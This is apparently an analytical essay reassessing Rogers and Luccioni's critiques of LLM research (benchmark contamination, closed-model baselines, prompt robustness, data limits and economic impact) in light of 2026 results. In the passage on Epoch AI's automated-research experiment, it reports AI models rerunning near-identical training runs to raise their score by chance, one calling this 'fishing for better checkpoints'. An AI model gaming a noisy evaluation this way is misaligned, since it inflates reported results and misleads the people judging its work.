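Test questions can also reach a company through its customers. In a footnote, Rogers and Luccioni suggested that OpenAI might have trained on the "trickiest test cases" that thousands of researchers had submitted to GPT-3. Until spring 2023, OpenAI could use such data unless the customer opted out. Rogers had argued in the essay that opting out does not protect a public benchmark, because one careless colleague can expose it. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), Simone Balloccu and colleagues found that many researchers had given benchmark data to ChatGPT in ways that allowed OpenAI to train on it, though none of this establishes that OpenAI did so.

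In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He also claimed that his work with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had influenced the company's direction (Ferreira, *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, 2026). OpenAI denied having seen the work. It said that his prompts over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, September 2026).

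The other dispute concerned an enzyme system that Anthropic said its Claude agents had found. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported this in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.

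Neither case is good evidence that companies train on prompts, since both critics also suspected that people had played a part. Leaked answers can make a benchmark score worthless, but a leaked idea would not make the Navier–Stokes proof incorrect. It would change who deserves the credit and how much the AI did by itself. As with benchmarks, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company says.

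### The rule against closed baselines

In 2024, a year after Rogers proposed her rule that a required baseline must be open and reasonably reproducible, she and Luccioni gave four reasons not to use closed models as baselines. First, contamination may inflate a closed model's scores and make competing with it look hopeless. Second, using such baselines makes it normal to compare systems that may differ in size, data and design. Third, results become harder to reproduce. Fourth, academics do free work for the company and pay for access, often with public money, while laboratories that cannot afford access fall behind. They made an exception for some analyses of closed models, such as audits and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its failures).

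OpenAI's original Codex, a 2021 model for writing code and not the later tool of the same name, illustrates the third reason. According to Blankvoort's *The benefits of open-source AI* (2026), nearly a hundred papers had used it. OpenAI had retired the model by April 2023, and because it had never been available to download, nobody could rerun those experiments on their own copy.

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) worked out in more detail what researchers can learn from a closed model. They describe three problems. The company can change or withdraw the model. The user cannot separate the model from the software around it, such as hidden instructions, filters and web search. The service usually returns only text, without the full set of probabilities behind it. How much these problems matter depends on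 the purpose of the study.

| Purpose | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Suitable | Suitable |
| Generate solutions that people can check | Suitable | Suitable |
| Measure a model's performance | Only if the version stays fixed | Suitable |
| Compare models | Only if the version stays fixed and the user can isolate the model | Suitable |
| Study a model's internal workings | Unsuitable | Sometimes suitable |

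This largely supports Rogers, who had also accepted closed models as proof that a level of performance was possible. Michaelov and colleagues would also accept them in studies of how people use deployed systems and what harm those systems do. They add that downloadable weights do not solve contamination.

### If the best models are closed

The main objection to leaving out closed models is that they are the best ones. A paper that reports a failure in a weaker model may lead readers to think all LLMs fail, even if the leading systems solved the problem months earlier. A method that greatly improves an open model may have little practical use if a closed model already does the task without it.

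Rogers advised authors to claim only an improvement over the best open system. If ChatGPT does better, she wrote, outsiders can't tell whether the reason is a clever design or suitable training data. This advice works for a paper about a new method, but not for one about what AI can currently do, where leaving out the strongest systems makes the conclusion wrong or out of date. Michaelov and colleagues reply that researchers should not choose a closed model on reported performance alone, but their framework allows closed models as existence proofs, which is often all a paper on current capabilities needs.

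The objection applies more strongly to Rogers's advice than to her rule. The rule only stops reviewers from demanding a closed baseline, so authors can still include one. Elsewhere in the essay she went further and wrote that, in the short term, the only option seemed to be not to trust or produce benchmark results for models whose training data nobody could compare with the test data. Following that advice strictly would have kept researchers from measuring the most widely used systems.

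How much a study loses by using open models depends on how far they lag behind closed ones. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed models. Publishing a paper can take that long, so a study of the best open-weight model need not be much more dated than one of a closed model. The gap also varies by task. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* summarizes Nathan Lambert's argument that a widely cited index hides this variation by averaging about ten tests. Fewer models would meet Rogers's 2023 definition of "open", which requires documented training data, and those models are generally weaker.

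Researchers use both open and closed models, partly for different purposes. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles compared more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required access to the weights with more than 130 that used closed models. They identified kinds of research that are possible only, or mainly, with open weights. Because they selected the first group for needing the weights, their counts are not evidence of which kind of model researchers prefer. Michaelov and colleagues cite other surveys in which the use of closed models was common and in many cases growing.

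### Adoption by ACL Rolling Review

ACL Rolling Review adopted a softer version of Rogers's rule on 21 October 2024. Its reviewer guidelines now list "the authors should compare to a 'closed' model X" among common problems with reviews. Under the guidelines, such a request is reasonable only if it "directly bears on the claim the authors are making", because test data may be contaminated and too little is known about closed models. Authors can report a reviewer who ignores this. Unlike the 2023 rule, the guideline lets a reviewer ask for a closed baseline when a paper claims to beat every existing system, which answers much of the objection about relevance.

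The changelog says that the update drew on edits that Rogers and Jordan Boyd-Graber had made for the 2023 ACL conference, so it is not an independent endorsement. But it made her argument part of the instructions for reviewers across the association's conferences. ACL's publication ethics policy separately encourages authors who need LLMs for their research to use open ones.

As of 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other research venue with a policy on studying closed models. They want reviewers to be able to reject a paper that draws conclusions from a closed model without justifying its use. They also suggest that conferences consider requiring authors to complete a checklist on the subject.

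## Robustness, scale and usefulness against later results

The ICML paper's other four claims concern how well LLMs work, why they work and how widely people use them. Rogers and Luccioni mostly replied by describing the models of 2023 and 2024. Better models can make those descriptions out of date, but not false. In one reply, however, they named a limit on what computation could achieve, which later results can contradict.

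### Robustness

Rogers and Luccioni accepted that unfamiliar input no longer broke a system completely, but argued that LLMs were still brittle in other ways. Models often relied on narrow rules of thumb, and failed when researchers altered a task so that those rules no longer applied. Models also made mistakes when adding numbers. Changes to a prompt that would hardly matter to a person could produce a very different answer. In one evaluation that Rogers and Luccioni cite, all 30 models were sensitive to the prompt's format and to the choice of worked examples.

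The remark about addition has held up worst against later results. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that people a few years earlier mocked the leading models because they could not multiply numbers consistently. By late 2026, systems from the companies that made those models were solving famous open problems.

The evidence on prompt wording is mixed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews much work that supports Rogers. In one study of 20 models and 39 tasks, paraphrasing the prompts changed both the models' scores and their ranking. In another, a version of Llama 2 scored 45 percentage points higher with the best prompt than with the worst. Llama 2 dates from 2023, though, so that gap is a poor guide to current models.

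Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They found that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts came from the scoring. Some scoring programs require an exact string, so a model that answers "car" gets no credit if the answer key has "automobile". Others compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, regardless of what it writes. Either kind can record a failure when a new prompt leads the model to phrase a correct answer differently. Rogers and Luccioni had found a similar argument convincing when Schaeffer and his co-authors used it against sudden jumps in ability, but here it weakens their own evidence.

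A smaller check in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also found little sensitivity to wording. The test questions ask, for example, whether to attend first to an unframed watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded the questions, and 262 rewrites passed a quality check. None of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable change in how often it put the dog, or its equivalent, first. However, this is an average over many questions, so opposite changes on individual questions could have cancelled out.

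Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites one study in which larger models were more robust, and another in which even strong models did much worse with their least favourable prompt, which was hard to predict. Rogers and Luccioni worried about this kind of failure, giving the example of asylum seekers turned down because of a machine translation error. Altered test items can also still cause problems, as Chen and colleagues found when they disguised the older coding projects in SWE-bench Verified. The 2024 description now overstates how much wording matters on average, but a hospital or an immigration office still has good reason to test many wordings.

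### Few-shot and fine-tuned models

By 2024, papers introducing new LLMs often reported only scores obtained without fine-tuning, which gave the impression that no other result mattered. Rogers and Luccioni replied that a few-shot model was "not at all guaranteed to win" against a model trained for the task. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, they noted that GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with worked examples in its prompt, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa averaged 84.6 with roughly one five-hundredth of the parameters. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT and counts as an LLM under their definition, so this compares two ways of using LLMs. They agreed that LLMs fine-tuned for the task were probably the best method available.

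The two models date from 2019 and 2020, so their scores don't show which approach would perform better today. The claim is modest enough that one example establishes it, and even many later wins by prompted models would not refute it.

It has also become harder to test. Developers now fine-tune commercial models on large collections of tasks before releasing them. If they do not list those tasks, an outsider cannot tell whether a model given five examples in its prompt had already seen others in training. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 beat fine-tuned models on six of seven verbal reasoning tasks, but Rogers and Luccioni pointed out that it gave no details of how it had chosen the models or the tests. The practical advice has held up better than the numbers, and it is that someone with a narrow task and plenty of labelled examples should try fine-tuning a small model before assuming that a large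 one with a good prompt will do better.

### Data as a limit on computation

The paper's boldest claim is that LLMs can get new knowledge only from sources that people create. A chess or Go program, by contrast, can play against itself, and the rules determine who won, so more computation gives it more to learn from. For LLMs, Rogers and Luccioni concluded that "computation can only take us as far as the data goes". The claim covers later models as well as those of 2024, and it implies that LLMs will stop improving in areas where human sources run out.

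Reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes training an LLM more like training a program to play Go. Developers start with a model that has already learned from human text. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one, and the training process adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The program can compare a sum with an answer key, run tests on code, or check a proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. People supply the problems and the checker but don't have to write out the solutions. DeepSeek relied heavily on this method to train R1, the model whose written reasoning Cornish and Rogers tested.

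The method has its own limit, because the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A thousand attempts give a 63% chance of success when *p* = 0.001, but no amount of computation helps when *p* = 0. Human text therefore still matters a lot, because it gives the model its initial chance of success.

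Rogers and Luccioni could reply that the problems and the checker are human knowledge too. They had already written that developers who synthesize data for a model's weak areas are in effect injecting manually curated knowledge. But people also wrote the rules of Go, which Rogers and Luccioni treated as an exception to the limit. By that standard, mathematics and much of programming should be exceptions too. Their statement holds up better for tasks that no program can check reliably, such as writing history or giving legal advice.

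### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has provided the hardest test of the claim. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

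In December, djbinder looked at the 100 open problems that mathematicians mention most often in papers and counted 32 resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

A model can't copy a finished proof if a problem is unsolved, but some problems thought to be open have a forgotten solution in print. Much of AI's early help with the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős consisted of finding such papers. A forgotten solution is implausible for the most famous problems, because specialists had followed them for decades.

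Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, so the models were not simply trying huge numbers of cases until one broke a conjecture. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The models did draw on human techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses, Roman Sauer describes a trick he has used several times. It replaces a manifold (a kind of geometric space) with an object built using ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended that work in a second paper. Sauer found the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he said "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions "deeply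 creative".

A similar result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing region. Leech and colleagues report that the 199-page paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the full Riemann hypothesis, which states that every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

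Whether these results refute Rogers and Luccioni depends on what they meant by "data". The models have clearly gone beyond the data if it means worked solutions or statements of the facts, but may not have if it includes every technique that contributed to a proof. The first reading is closer to the text, since Rogers and Luccioni write that new knowledge has to come from people. A proof of an open conjecture is new knowledge, and in these cases computation produced much of it.

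The results are still not emergence under the no-exposure definition, because developers trained the models on a great deal of mathematics and deliberately train them to solve mathematical problems. However, the results do show generalization well beyond recall. An open problem with a computer-checked proof also provides part of the methodology that Rogers found missing in 2023, because researchers can know that the finished answer was not in the training data without searching it.

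### Falling costs and automated research

Rogers and Luccioni also doubted that size explained the success of LLMs. From BERT to PaLM, developers had increased both the number of parameters, about 1,500-fold, and the amount of training text, more than 200-fold, so nobody could tell which had helped more. Small models trained on carefully chosen data, such as Microsoft's Phi, did surprisingly well.

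Later price data fit this view. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question with GPT-5.6 Luna.

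This is only indirect evidence about size, because companies can cut a model's price without shrinking it, by running it more efficiently or accepting a lower profit. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition brings the price down. Cheaper hardware cannot be the main cause of the fall, because the cost of a given score has fallen much faster than the cost of computing. Better training and more efficient models probably account for a good part of it, which counts against the idea that scale is all you need but does not show that scale has stopped helping at the frontier.

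An attempt to automate AI research provides better support for the data limit. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of training a model further after pretraining. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

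Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical runs to get a better score by chance, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score in the experiment by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Rogers and Luccioni would expect a model to do better when the idea was in its training data. But Astra fell short of the original method, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up. Missing knowledge was therefore not the only obstacle, since the models had trouble implementing a method they had probably seen.

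The contrast with mathematics may have a lot to do with how results are checked. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, whereas a training run gives a noisy score that can rise by luck. If so, a shortage of reliable feedback limits progress more than a shortage of human text. One experiment with one target invention cannot settle this, and Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress "exceptionally fast".

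Agents do better on shorter pieces of research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that they complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They still fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models. A November 2026 *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

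### General-purpose technology

Rogers and Luccioni took their test of a general-purpose technology from the economists Lipsey and Carlaw. Such a technology must be single and recognizable, have many uses, come into wide use across the economy, and create many spillovers, meaning effects on other activities and technologies. In 2024 they found it "hard to assert" that LLMs qualified. They limited this judgment to the time of writing, and advised against grouping LLMs with the printing press until researchers could properly assess the adoption of LLMs.

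They argued that the term "LLM" covers systems too different to count as a single technology. This was always their weakest point, because their own three-part definition picks out a recognizable family of systems, and electricity counts as a single technology even though it covers everything from dynamos to light bulbs.

The variety of uses for general models is now hard to dispute, since the same models write software, prove theorems and conduct interviews. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports tests of models on Epoch's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% by the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. In an earlier, smaller test, AI had failed every task.

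Near-daily use of AI has also more than doubled, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026). The paper's statement that LLMs were not widely used in most economic activities is becoming outdated, although frequent use does not mean that a business depends on the technology. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic chose these companies from its own customers, so the interviews do not show how common such changes are.

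Spillovers are the hardest to judge. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 mathematical results, but had no doubt that people who understood the ideas would find some. Mathematics itself is already changing, and Tim Santens, another contributor to the collection by Proofs and Prompts, expects it to undergo "a massive transformation".

Better measurements exist for software, where AI tools have increased coding much more than product releases. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied about 100,000 developers who used successive generations of AI tools. Coding activity rose by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. For agents that work alongside a developer, Huxiu's Chinese-language summary, *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), reports increases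 of 741% in lines of code, 65% in proposed code changes and 20% in releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by how poorly AI's output substitutes for the human work that follows it, such as reviewing, combining and distributing the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code was useless without a matching increase in human work. A simple calculation shows how restrictive that is. Let *A* be the amount of code and *H* the amount of human work, both equal to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, the economists' standard formula for output is

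*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* rises by 180% and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but the example shows why much faster coding need not produce much more software.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same kind of bottleneck at 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output or employment. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and more of the proposed changes needed revision. Huxiu reports that more new apps appeared after mid-2025, but customers' total use of them in the first three months after release did not grow in any of the four app stores studied.

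These results are evidence against large immediate gains, but weaker evidence against calling LLMs a general-purpose technology. Electric motors also did little for factory output until owners redesigned factories around them. The people Anthropic interviewed said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing jobs and workplaces, which takes much longer than subscribing to an AI service.
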